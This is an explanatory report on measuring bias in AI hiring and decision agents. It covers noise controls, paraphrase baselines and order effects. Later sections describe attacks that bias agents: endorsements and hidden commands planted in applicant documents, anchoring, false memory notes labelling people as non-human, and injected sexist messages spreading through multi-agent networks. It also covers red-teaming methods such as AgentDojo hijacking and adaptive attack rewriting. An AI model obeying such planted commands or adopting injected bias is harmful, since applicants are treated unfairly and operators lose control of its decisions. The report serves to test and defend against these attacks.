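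Requests for more information did not differ reliably between groups. Haiku's rates in hiring ranged from 8.3% to 16.7%, but the shuffling test gave a *p*-value of 78%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a *p*-value of 6.3%, narrowly missing significance, because a programming error had discarded two-thirds of Haiku's data. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, disparity did not grow steadily as the instructions became more elaborate.

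With 24 matched sets and two replicates, the method would detect a shift of half a noise standard deviation in one group's scores about two times in three. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 sets and three replicates, which would detect the same shift 97% of the time and require 648 runs for six groups. They estimate that 1,080 single calls to Haiku would cost about $2.20, though a full agent that makes several calls and uses tools would cost more.

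### Checking whether any change of wording has the same effect

Replicates measure how much an agent varies when its input stays the same, but not how much it varies when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, switched the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without the paraphrase figure, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

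They also tested two Llama models on questions about whether patients needed treatment, altering either the patient's gender or the style of writing. Of 24 combinations of model, question and alteration, 14 had effects larger than the noise between repeated runs, so a tester who relied on repeated runs alone would have reported all 14. Twelve of them could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing.

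The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the cue does. On one of the questions, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%. Comparing a one-word gender change with a thorough rewrite would therefore make the gender effect look too small.

This method can be too strict, because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the threshold a real bias has to exceed. It can still detect small effects. When Yang and colleagues switched professional biographies from male to female, the odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" rather than "nurse" fell by about 40%. Very few of its final answers changed, because it usually favoured one answer strongly enough that the shift did not reverse its choice.

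For a test based on names, the closest equivalent is to replace one name with another from the same group. If the invented agent's decisions changed as often between two white men's names as between a white man's and a Black man's, its sensitivity to names would not be evidence of racial bias. AgentFairBench has no such control, and acknowledges that using five names per group doesn't fully separate the effect of particular names from the effect of the group.

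### Studies that point in other directions

Caucasian men fared well in a study from Singapore. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements and produced 4,000 variants, all without names. The variants signalled ethnicity and gender through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people in Singapore associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. A Malay variant might list the Malay language and volunteering at a mosque.

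Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian cues generally ranked highest and those with Malay and Indian cues lowest. When the models compared each variant with a version that had no cues, résumés with cues for Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32 out of eight. The win rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models for a brief explanation did not reliably narrow this gap, which rose slightly to an average of 7.2 points.

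The models easily guessed ethnicity from the languages alone, so deleting names from applications doesn't remove that information. A tester who varies only names would also miss bias triggered by these other cues. But these cues are harder to interpret than names, because a robotics club may indicate technical skill as well as gender. To check this, Tan and colleagues ran some comparisons in which only the language differed, for jobs that did not require it. All four models they tested chose the Chinese version most often.

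AgentFairBench leaves out religion as a cue. For *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed 1,200 prompts, each with Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular versions. The tasks include hiring, lending, content moderation and summaries of refugee claims, with evidence that could support either decision. The design is useful, but Mohammad and Sheikh describe their numerical results as placeholders, so the paper provides no evidence yet about whether the bias exists or how large it is.

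Its main measure for decisions also needs a correction. Mohammad and Sheikh average the absolute difference between matched cases and treat anything above zero as asymmetry. If noise alone makes two identical cases differ by three points, a fair model would score three points of asymmetry. Reporting the direction as well, as they propose, would help, but a tester would still need to run each case several times.

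Some studies of agents, including the evacuation experiment by Li, Shirado and Das, have the model play members of different groups, so their results are weak evidence about how an agent judges applicants. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 personas of different races, genders and political views and asked it to make everyday choices in character. They found 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. For example, every non-binary persona made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

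The atlas can't show how common such bias is either, because the researchers were searching for it. If a situation produced no significant difference, they could have the model replace it up to three times, and they did not adjust the *p*-values. With four attempts at a 5% threshold, a topic with no real effect would have up to a 19% chance of entering the atlas. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the cases, though. When Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 of them with two other models, the groups' choices had the same relative order more than 90% of the time.

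### Why the directions differ

Most of these results come from different cues, tasks and countries, so they don't contradict one another. Being read as Chinese means something different in a Singaporean job application than in an American one. The models differ too. Tan and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which models favoured white-associated profiles over Black-associated ones, and the models in AgentFairBench are mostly newer. Morla and colleagues don't explain their result.

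The form of the question can change the answer even when the cue stays the same. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, describes an earlier study in which models chose women more often than equally qualified men, but showed no apparent difference when they assessed each résumé separately. In his own tests of 20 models, most slightly favoured women for benefits such as promotions and loans but treated the sexes about equally when choosing whom to lay off or evict.

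Morla and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities when the prompts were short and simplified, but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail. Finding no disparity with a 60-word profile is therefore weak evidence about an agent that reads full applications, a company description and its own notes, which is another reason to test the whole agent.

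Names convey more than race and gender. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names they used. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also associated Black-associated names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and never did so for white-associated names. In 95% of ratings of Hispanic-associated names, they assumed the person was foreign-born. A model that penalised Hispanic-associated names might therefore be reacting to supposed immigration status rather than ethnicity.

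Ease of pronunciation could account for part of the main finding, because white men's names were rated the second hardest to pronounce of the six groups, and "Geoffrey Schroeder" was the hardest individual name. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, white men's names still came last in three of the four significant results. This makes pronunciation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

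The reason for the difference may matter little to applicants, since someone rejected because their name sounded poor or foreign has still lost the job because of their name. But it matters to anyone who wants to fix the agent or describe the finding as racial bias.

### The order of the candidates

An agent that compares applicants may favour one for being listed first. Most of the models Rozado tested tended to choose the first-listed candidate for promotions, loans and other benefits.

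Order effects can look like group bias. Suppose the invented agent has no preference between groups but picks the first applicant in a pair 70% of the time. If the firm lists applicants alphabetically and people from group A come first in 60% of the pairs, group A will win 54% of the comparisons and group B 46%. Shuffling the list would remove the gap, but telling the agent to ignore ethnicity would not.

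The usual control is to run every comparison twice, reversing the candidates' positions the second time, and average the results, as Tan and colleagues did. However, an agent that always chose the first candidate would then score exactly 50% for both groups and appear perfectly fair, even though it was ignoring the applications. The tester should therefore also report how often reversing the order changes which candidate the agent chooses.

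Scoring applicants one at a time avoids the problem only if the agent carries nothing over from one to the next, but the invented agent keeps notes. A tester can reset the memory before every run to isolate the effect of the name, then repeat the test with memory switched on and the applications in random order. A gap that appears only in the second test must come from what the agent has stored or the order in which it read the applications.

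## Attacks that push an agent towards a biased choice

Once a tester knows how an agent treats people without interference, the next step is to test whether attacks can bias its choices. An attack can reach the agent through the documents it reads, the phrasing of a question, the records it holds about the people involved, or messages from other agents. Each test needs a control run that is identical except for the attack.

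### Cues in the documents an agent reads

Applicants to the invented firm can attack its agent only through what they submit. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* measured how far such content can change a choice. Four models had to pick the best option from a small pool, typically of five, in 600 tasks, 200 each on recruitment, shopping and academic papers. In recruitment, the best candidate met all three job requirements (education, experience and skills), and each rival met exactly two. In shopping, the best product met every condition in the customer's request, and each rival missed one.

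Each model chose once from the original options and once after the researchers added something to one of the weaker options. Because every task has a right answer, the experiment can show that an addition made the choice worse. If the options had been equally good, it could have shown only that the choice changed.

The table gives the share of recruitment tasks in which each model chose the best candidate, before and after the addition.

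| Added to a weaker candidate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement from a senior figure | 64.5% → 44.0% | 83.5% → 41.5% | 82.0% → 73.5% | 80.0% → 74.5% |
| Prestigious university or employer | 64.5% → 54.0% | 87.0% → 87.5% | 82.0% → 72.0% | 80.0% → 86.5% |
| Claim of a rival job offer | 64.5% → 71.0% | 76.5% → 83.5% | 82.0% → 86.0% | 80.0% → 88.0% |
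| Irrelevant text | 64.5% → 45.0% | 56.5% → 47.5% | 82.0% → 71.5% | 80.0% → 51.0% |
| Command to choose this candidate | 64.5% → 25.5% | 67.5% → 94.5% | 82.0% → 61.5% | 80.0% → 55.0% |

Endorsements made all four models less accurate and halved Gemini 3 Pro's score. Adding urgency by having a weaker candidate claim to have another offer made the models choose the best candidate slightly more often. In shopping, the most dependable cue was a claim that many people had bought the product, which lowered every model's accuracy by at least 18.5 percentage points. Marketing phrases such as time-limited discounts lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86% to 68% but changed the other three models' accuracy by no more than 2.5 points.

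The row for irrelevant text makes some of these results harder to interpret. The researchers treat it as another attack, but it also works as a control, because it shows the effect of adding words to a candidate's entry that have no bearing on the job. In three of the four models, irrelevant text did about as much damage as the endorsement, or more. In a separate test, GPT-4o chose the altered candidate in 13% of tasks before any addition, 26.5% after an endorsement and 28% after irrelevant text. It may therefore have been reacting to the extra text rather than to the authority of the person quoted. To attribute the effect to the endorsement, a tester needs to compare it with an irrelevant passage of the same length, just as a test of names needs a comparison with harmless rewording.

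The scores before any cue was added also vary more than they should. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on unaltered candidates ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across the recruitment tests, although the cues could not have affected it. Its apparent gain of 27 points after a command, to 94.5%, is therefore weak evidence that the command helped, since that is only slightly above its highest score on unaltered candidates. Its fall to 41.5% after an endorsement is more convincing because that is 15 points below its lowest.

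Some of the cues are false evidence rather than appeals to a bias. To add prestige, the researchers rewrote a weaker application so that the candidate claimed, for example, a degree from MIT or a leading role at Google. An employer who believed those claims would have good reason to prefer the candidate. If the agent believes them too, it needs to verify them, which the invented agent could do only with a suitable tool. To test its judgement instead, the firm could submit two reference letters with identical wording, one signed by the applicant's former manager and one by a senior official who never worked with the applicant. The official's title is no evidence of the applicant's ability, so a higher score for that letter would suggest that the agent defers to status.

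A judgement attack can also create unequal treatment if it works better for some people than for others. Suppose the official's signature raises the invented agent's rate of advancing applicants by ten points for applicants with group A names and by four for those with group B names. The attack has added a six-point gap between the groups, even though nobody mentioned ethnicity. To detect this, the tester has to add the same letter to every copy in a matched set.

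### Commands hidden in a document

The last row of the table measures hijacking rather than biased judgement. A hidden command can succeed because the model receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's document as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

The same study has evidence that the two weaknesses are separate. It compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a DeepSeek model of the same size that had learned to reason at length before answering. In the shopping tasks, a hidden command cut the Qwen model's accuracy from 89.5% to 8.5%. Reasoning helped, but the DeepSeek model's accuracy still fell from 91% to 45%. A claim of popularity lowered both models to the same accuracy, 66.5%, from 82.5% for Qwen and 87.5% for DeepSeek. An agent's resistance to hidden commands is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to persuasion, and a tester should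 report the success rates of the two attacks separately.

A warning in the system prompt reduced both problems in GPT-4o. In recruitment, an endorsement then lowered accuracy by 2 points instead of 8.5, and a command, which had lowered it by 20.5 points, no longer did so. But the model still chose the candidate named in the command 8.5 points more often than it had without the command. This did not lower accuracy, because the model chose other weaker candidates less often. An attack on the invented agent could likewise shift a place from one rejected applicant to another, and the tester would notice only by recording who gained. The firm would also have to check that the warning didn't make its agent disregard honest references.

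These attacks are most dangerous when the candidates are closely matched. When the best candidate met three requirements and the others only one, GPT-4o chose correctly in about 99% of tasks, and neither endorsements nor commands had any noticeable effect. When the best candidate met only one more requirement than the others, an endorsement lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points and a command by 23.5. This suggests that an applicant who misses most of the requirements would gain little from these attacks, at least with this model and such clear criteria.

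### Anchors

Framing attacks keep the relevant facts the same and change how they appear. Anchoring is the best-studied example, and it shows how much the measured effect depends on the control condition.

Takenami and colleagues had pairs of models negotiate the price of 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining. In the control condition, neither side had instructions about anchoring. In the second condition, the seller was told to open with a price above its target. In the third, the buyer also knew about the tactic. Each condition included 322 negotiations, two per item.

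The researchers scored the seller's result as

*u* = (*p* − *m*) ÷ (*t* − *m*),

where *p* is the agreed price, *t* is the seller's target and *m* is the lowest price the seller is assumed to accept. A score of 1 means that the seller got its target, and 0 means that it got its minimum. When GPT-4o played both sides, the seller's average score was 0.61 in the control condition, 0.98 with the high opening price and 0.92 when the buyer knew about the tactic.

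For example, if a seller hopes to get $100 for an item and the buyer hopes to pay $50, the researchers' method would set the seller's minimum at $65. The three scores then correspond to prices of about $86 without the tactic, $99 with it, and $97 with both the tactic and a warning. The warning therefore saved the buyer only $2 of the $13 that the tactic had added. Warnings helped other models more. When Qwen2.5 played both sides, they removed about half of the seller's gain.

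Anchoring may not explain all of the price rise. A seller told to open high may also bargain harder afterwards, and a buyer might reasonably take a high opening price as a sign that the seller won't settle for much less. The control condition can't separate these explanations, because the instruction affects everything the seller says.

*Anchors in the Machine* has a tighter design. Each question appears in two versions that are identical apart from one number, and the high number is always 55 above the low one. Rather than collect single answers, the study reads off the probability that the model assigns to every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and calculates the average. If *pᵢ* is the probability of answer *i*, the average is

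*E* = Σ *i* × *pᵢ*,

and the anchoring effect is *E* after the high number minus *E* after the low one.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can reveal an effect that the agent's answers don't show. Suppose an agent is choosing between scores of 70 and 80 for an applicant. After a low anchor, it gives 70 a probability of 70% and 80 a probability of 30%, so the average is 73. After a high anchor, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and the average is 74.5. At temperature zero the agent would answer 70 both times, and a tester who saw only the answers would conclude that the anchor had no effect.

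Most of the shifts in the study were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely. The six models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, are small and long outdated, so these findings mean little for a current agent. The method works on any model whose probabilities are available. If a hosted model's are not, the tester can approximate them by running the same input many times.

The invented firm would need at least three versions of the reference letter: one that suggests a score of 96, one that suggests 41 and one with no number. Comparing the first two shows whether the number matters. Comparing the first with the third shows whether an applicant would gain by including a number. An agent that gives the score some weight isn't necessarily making an error, because a referee's score might be honest evidence about the applicant. A meaningless number, such as a file reference at the top of the letter,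 would be a purer test of anchoring, although few attackers would choose it.

### Eight errors of judgement in 45 models

*The Bias is in the Details* is the broadest of the framing studies. The researchers worked with psychologists on 220 scenarios covering eight errors. They filled in each scenario 25 ways and wrote every version at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts per model. OpenAI's o4-mini gave biased answers least often (17.8%), and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave them most often (57.3%).

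Two of the eight errors are particularly relevant to hiring. Representativeness means judging likelihood by how well someone fits a stereotype, such as assuming that the man with tattoos and baggy clothes must be the photographer. It was among the hardest errors to avoid, and even o4-mini made it in 28% of answers. Overattribution means attributing behaviour to character while ignoring circumstances. The paper's example is an interviewer who concludes that an irritable candidate is a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong.

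Longer prompts usually reduced bias. On average, models showed availability bias (judging risk by how easily an example comes to mind) in 28% of answers with the shortest prompt, and in 13% when the prompt included a request for a careful, objective answer. But overattribution rose from 33% to 42% once the prompt restated the situation in more detail, possibly because the restatement drew attention to the misleading part. A firm that adds detail to its system prompt to make an agent more careful may therefore make one kind of error more common.

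These rates measure how often a model gave the biased answer but don't show how much the framing changed its answers, which makes weak models hard to assess. In one scenario, people laugh as somebody enters a room, and the model is asked whether this is good, bad or neither. Either "good" or "bad" counts as biased, so a model that guessed at random would score 67%. Part of the smallest model's 57.3% could be ordinary confusion. To separate confusion from bias, a tester would give each model the same question without the loaded detail and subtract that score from the original.

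The framing studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since replaced, so their scores do not describe current models. The recommender study is more recent and includes Gemini 3 Pro. An endorsement reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy more than that of any older model in the study, so there is no reason to assume that such weaknesses shrink with each generation.

An attacker can also combine several biases. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, found that some combinations weakened models' refusals of harmful requests more than single biases did, while in others the biases interfered with each other. A tester can use four versions of a document to test whether the same is true of decisions about people. Suppose the invented agent advances 40% of applicants with a plain letter, 44% when the letter suggests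 a high score, 46% when a senior official signs it, and 58% when it has both cues. If the effects of the two cues simply added up, the last figure would be 50%. The extra eight percentage points come from the combination, so a tester who tried only one cue at a time would miss them.

### Records of who is involved

An agent's profile and memory may contain statements about the people or systems it deals with. An attacker who changes those statements may be able to remove restraint that depends on them.

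*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* adapted a classic social psychology experiment to look for this. The researchers divided 64 agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. In each trial, one agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, and giving one recipient more meant giving the other less. To take an invented example, the options could run from 12 points for the first recipient and none for the second, through six each, to none for the first and 12 for the second. An impartial agent would choose options near the middle.

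The two recipients were both from the chooser's own group, both from the other group, or one from each. Trials with two recipients from the same group served as the control, because an agent that merely favoured options on the left of the menu would pick them in every kind of trial. The agents instead leaned towards their own group when the recipients came from different groups, and the difference was statistically significant under three versions of the trade-off.

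When the researchers told the agents that everybody in the other group was human, the agents' choices moved back to the middle and no longer differed reliably from the control. The paper attributes this to a learned norm of treating humans fairly, which holds back the models' preference for their own group but applies only when they take the others to be human.

The researchers then attacked that condition in two ways. In one, the attacker edited the agent's profile before the work began to say, falsely, that the others weren't human, so every later decision started from that claim. In the other, the attacker used an automated search to find effective short remarks and repeatedly added them to the notes that the agent stored after each trial. Both attacks brought back the bias against people, and defences that protected the agent's information about identity reduced it.

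The explanation is plausible but not the only one. Telling a model that the others are human might also trigger associations with the famous experiment, or with how a well-behaved assistant ought to answer. A statistically insignificant difference also doesn't prove that no bias remained. The experiment concerns points in a simulation, where the agent belongs to one of the groups, so the size of the effect would not carry over to a hiring agent.

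An agent could treat applicants carefully when it takes them to be real people and carelessly when it takes their files to be test data. If a stored note in the invented firm described every application from one recruitment website as artificial, the agent might stop checking those applicants' certificates or reject them without much thought. If that website mostly served one community, the result would be unequal treatment. The tester can submit the same applications with no note, with a note describing them as real, and with a note describing them as artificial. Including the note that describes them as real lets the tester see whether any difference comes from the false claim or just from the presence of a note.

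### Biased messages between agents

Some firms divide a decision among several agents. This gives an attacker another way to bias the decision, because if one agent makes a biased recommendation, others may adopt it. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such a recommendation spreads.

The researchers let a group of agents work on a case and, at a chosen point, replaced one agent's response with a prepared one, rather than trying to persuade an agent to be biased. The other agents received the replacement as if it were genuine. This gave the researchers exact control over what entered the group, but the experiment measures only what happens after somebody has taken over an agent's output, not how hard it is to do so.

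The agents made true-or-false predictions about people in three widely used datasets: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Each dataset supplied 1,000 cases, split equally between men and women, with equal numbers of true and false answers for each sex. The prepared response was always "true" for a man and "false" for a woman, with a justification based only on a crude stereotype.

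Five agents running the same model worked together in one of five arrangements.

| Network | What each agent sees | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Everybody decides, then revises twice after seeing the other four agents' answers | Majority vote |
| Mesh | The same, but each agent sees only three others | Majority vote |
| Star | A central agent sends its answer to four others, which send theirs back | Central agent |
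| Chain | Each agent sees only the answer of the one before | Fifth agent |
| Cycle | A chain whose last answer returns to the first agent | First agent |

The researchers replaced one to four responses in the fully connected and mesh networks, at either of two stages. In the star network, they replaced either the centre's response or those of one to four outer agents. They replaced one response at a time in the chain and cycle. They ran each arrangement five times with the replacement and five times without, using models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

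### Measuring movement towards and away from the bias

Counting changed decisions isn't enough, because an injected response might unsettle the other agents without winning them over. Chataigner and colleagues therefore record the direction of each change. Let *D*⁺ be the share of decisions that did not match the injected bias in the normal run but do match it after the injection, and *D*⁻ the share that matched before but no longer do. Then

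divergence = *D*⁺ + *D*⁻

net adoption = *D*⁺ − *D*⁻.

Suppose the invented firm replaces its single agent with five, and an attacker makes one of them recommend every man and reject every woman. The tester compares 1,000 decisions made by the other agents with and without the attack. With the attack, 80 decisions move towards the attacker's recommendation and 50 move away from it. Divergence is 13% and net adoption is 3%.

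Nearly half of the 13% could be noise if the five-agent system varies as much as the firm's original agent did in its null test (6%). Noise should change as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so it is less likely to explain the net figure. If each of the 130 changes had an even chance of going either way, 80 or more would move towards the bias less than 1% of the time.

When two groups have equal numbers of decisions, the gap between their rates changes by twice the net adoption, however the changed decisions divide between the groups. Suppose half of the 1,000 decisions concern men and half concern women. Among the men, 35 decisions change from reject to advance and 20 change from advance to reject, which raises the men's rate by 15 in 500, or three points. Among the women, 45 change from advance to reject and 30 change from reject to advance, which lowers the women's rate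 by three points. The men's rate therefore gains six points on the women's, twice the net adoption of three points.

The study averages both measures over all the agents and stages that the injected response could have influenced. It also distinguishes agents that only received the biased response from agents whose own response was replaced and that later had another turn. Agents in the second group see the biased response in their own history, as though they had written it.

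### Where in the network the bias enters

Chains and cycles were generally the most vulnerable. An agent in a chain hears from only one other agent, so when the attacker replaces that agent's answer, no other answer contradicts it. In a fully connected network, an agent receives one biased answer alongside three others. Even when the researchers replaced four of the five responses in this network, Qwen3-8B, one of the models most prone to adopting the bias, changed only 12% of its later decisions. With one to three replacements, most models barely changed their decisions.

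In the star network, which agent was attacked mattered more than how many were. Replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions when all of them ran Qwen3-8B, and 22% of the central agent's own final decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent. An attacker who could control only one agent would do far better to choose the central one.

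In a chain, later injections tended to do more damage. When the agents ran Gemma-4-26B, average divergence rose from 17% after an injection at the first agent to 30% after one at the fourth. Some of that increase may come from the averaging, because the average for the fourth agent covers only its immediate neighbour, while the average for the first also includes agents three or four steps away. But a late injection does have an advantage in changing the final decision, because fewer agents remain that could correct it.

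One result in the cycle suggests that testing with blunt attacks can understate the danger. Replacing the answer of the fifth agent, which reports directly to the first agent for the final decision, changed 14% of Qwen3-8B's final decisions. Replacing the fourth agent's answer changed 28%, even though the bias had to pass through the fifth agent first. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that an agent may recognise and reject an openly sexist justification but miss the bias once another agent has reworded it more mildly. They did not test this explanation, but an attacker who started with milder wording might do better than any of the injections in the study.

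The researchers measured fairness by comparing the share of truly positive cases that the system identified among men with the share among women. Injections widened the gap by up to 70 percentage points when Qwen3-8B agents were connected in a chain and up to 61 in a cycle, compared with at most 25 in a fully connected network.

### Four kinds of response

Divergence and net adoption together distinguish four ways in which the models responded.

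| Response | Divergence | Net adoption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | Low | Near zero | Gemma-4-26B in fully connected and mesh networks |
| Sensitive but undirected | High | Near zero | Gemma-4-12B in chains and cycles |
| Bias-adopting | High | Positive | Qwen3-8B |
| Bias-counteracting | High | Negative | Gemma-4-26B in chains and cycles |

The label applies to a model in a particular network, so Gemma-4-26B can appear twice. A bias-counteracting system isn't necessarily safe. If the agents in the invented example responded to a sexist recommendation by rejecting men they would otherwise have advanced, the attacker would still have caused unequal treatment.

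To check whether Qwen3-8B would adopt any response it received, biased or not, the researchers replaced responses with roughly random "true" or "false" answers, justified by matters such as education or medical history. These often changed more decisions than the sexist responses did, but net adoption of the gender bias stayed close to zero. So any injected response could disrupt the system, and its content determined whether the disruption favoured one sex. Without this control, a tester might mistake general instability for bias.

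The attack's effect is harder to measure in some of the other models because their decisions vary even without an attack. Normal runs differed substantially for both Qwen3.5 models and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, by as much as 39% on the hospital task, so much of the divergence in those systems was unrelated to the attack. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and the two Gemma models, two normal runs gave nearly identical decisions.

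The model's written explanations did not reliably reveal the bias. In a sample of cases about income, the researchers read Qwen3-8B's explanations for decisions that had been correct until the injection reversed them. After the injection, the model dismissed a woman's education or investment income as insufficient evidence of high earnings, but accepted similar evidence for a man, which it had previously found too weak. Sometimes it stated that gender should play no part and still reversed the decision. An auditor who searched the invented agents' notes for sexist language would miss these cases.

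The systems in this study are simpler than most that a firm would use. All five agents ran the same fairly small model and did the same job from the same information, without tools or human involvement. In a real hiring system, one agent might check certificates while another scores experience. An agent that has seen the original documents might be better able to reject a bad recommendation, or it might defer more readily to a specialist. The researchers suggest having agents decide independently before they share answers, and specially protecting the coordinator and the last agent before the decision. These suggestions follow from the results, but the study did not test them as defences.

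### What a vote can hide

A final vote may hide most of the changes in individual agents' votes. Suppose the invented firm's five agents vote four to one to advance an applicant, and an injected recommendation changes the vote to three to two. The attack has changed 20% of the agents' decisions, but the applicant still advances. A tester who looked only at the outcome would record that the attack had failed completely, although the applicant would be rejected if one more agent switched.

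In the mesh network, replacing four of Qwen3-8B's responses at the second stage changed 10% of the agents' later decisions but only 5% of the final ones. Unlike the mesh network, a chain has no vote, but an intermediate agent's change can still disappear if the next agent doesn't follow it.

Absorbing changes helps as long as it works. The tester still needs to measure the absorbed changes, because they show how close the system is to failing and the firm might later reduce the number of agents to save money.

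Group averages can hide changes in the final decisions too, because opposite changes cancel out. In a chain of Gemma-4-12B agents, an injection at the fourth agent reversed up to 20% of final decisions, but the gap between men and women hardly changed. Even when the average is stable, some people may be rejected who would otherwise have advanced. For a firm with several agents, the report should therefore give the share of individual agents' decisions that changed, the share of final decisions that changed, and the effect on each group.

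### Bias that grows without an attacker

A network of agents can also produce bias by itself. Each agent may pass on a slight preference, and the next may treat it as evidence and add its own. Chataigner and colleagues describe three studies that look for this without injecting anything. Madigan and co-authors examined how fair a group's final decisions are. Li, Gao and Wang studied how a network's shape and feedback loops affect the growth of bias, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when shares are equal. Nguyen and co-authors followed stereotyped responses from agent to agent to see where they began and how they spread.

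Measuring only the final decision shows whether applicants are treated unequally, but not which agent caused it. Following each agent's responses can locate where a bias grows, but it is hard to prove that one agent was responsible because, in a normal run, they all influence each other. Replacing a response shows whether that response caused the bias, since the rest of the system is the same in both runs, but it doesn't show how often such a response would arise naturally.

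As a middle course, the tester can prompt one agent to be biased and let it write its own responses. This is closer to what an insider or a careless operator might do, but the tester controls only the instruction, not what the agent passes on. According to Chataigner and colleagues, Ganesh and co-authors found that bias introduced this way could persist in hiring decisions after the biased prompt was removed. If that also happened in the invented firm, the firm would have to clear the stored messages as well as restore the original prompt, then run its matched sets again.

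To separate the bias that the network of agents adds from the bias that an attacker adds, the tester needs to measure three setups on the same applications. Suppose the invented firm's single agent advances group A at a rate two percentage points higher than group B. The gap is five points with the five-agent system, and 11 points when an attacker injects a response into that system. The network added three points and the attacker added six. Comparing the attacked system directly with the single agent would attribute all nine points to the attacker. The firm might then secure its messages perfectly and still run a system with more than twice the gap of the agent it replaced.

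## Running the attacks and scoring them

After choosing what to attack, a tester has to decide who or what will write the attacks, how many attempts each attack gets and how to tell whether it worked. These choices can change the measured success rate severalfold, even if the agent stays the same.

### Fixed suites and adapted attacks

The method that takes the least effort is a fixed suite, a set of attacks that is written once and run unchanged. It suits routine comparisons between versions because every version faces the same attacks. However, it does not reproduce the way real attackers adapt to an agent.

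AgentDojo, developed at ETH Zurich, is a leading suite for testing whether attackers can hijack an agent. It simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each, the agent has a legitimate task but comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, this version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for it. They developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded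 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so neither figure applies to current agents. But both measurements used the same model, so the 70-percentage-point difference came from the attacks. A firm that had run only the fixed suite would have concluded that about one attack in nine works.

It was important to test the attacks on tasks that had not been used to develop them. If the invented firm keeps rewording a reference letter until it gets ten unqualified applicants through, the final wording may depend on some peculiarity of those ten applications, so the firm has to measure the letter's success on other applications. CAISI also tried the new attacks in the other three AgentDojo settings, where they worked too.

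### Expert and public testers

Expert attackers are expensive. They are most likely to be worth the cost before an agent's first release, or when a firm adopts a new model or gives the agent a powerful new tool. The firm can then add their successful attacks to its fixed suite and rerun them cheaply.

A public competition brings in many more people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one hosted by the company Gray Swan. Over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

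Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A firm with a small budget could therefore have its experts attack the most resistant version of its agent first, then try the successful attacks on the other versions.

Competitions are better at finding failures that a participant can see immediately, such as an agent sending a forbidden email, than at finding unequal treatment, which a single rejection doesn't reveal. The invented firm could therefore ask outsiders to suggest attacks, but it would have to measure the effect on each group itself.

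### Models that revise their attacks

Language models can also write attacks, and they do better when they can see how the agent responded. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system. First, a model reads a list of the agent's tools and writes test cases that cover many harmful outcomes and several routes to each. For example, an agent might leak a password in response to a request from its user or an instruction in an email. Then, for up to three rounds, an attacking model rewrites each case that the agent refused, perhaps by adding urgency or citing an authority.

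The rewritten case must keep the original harmful goal and the expected sequence of tool calls. Otherwise the attacking model could raise its success rate by making the request harmless.

The researchers varied the information given to the attacking model, DeepSeek-R1, to find out how much feedback helps. The table gives the share of initially refused cases that succeeded within three rounds.

| What the attacking model saw | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
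|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Its own failed attempts | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Its failed attempts and the agent's actions and replies | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Letting the attacker see what the agent had done raised the success rate by five to eight percentage points. An applicant to the invented firm sees only the decision email, so a test with this much feedback would probably overstate what an applicant could achieve. It would be a fairer test of an insider who can read the agent's logs.

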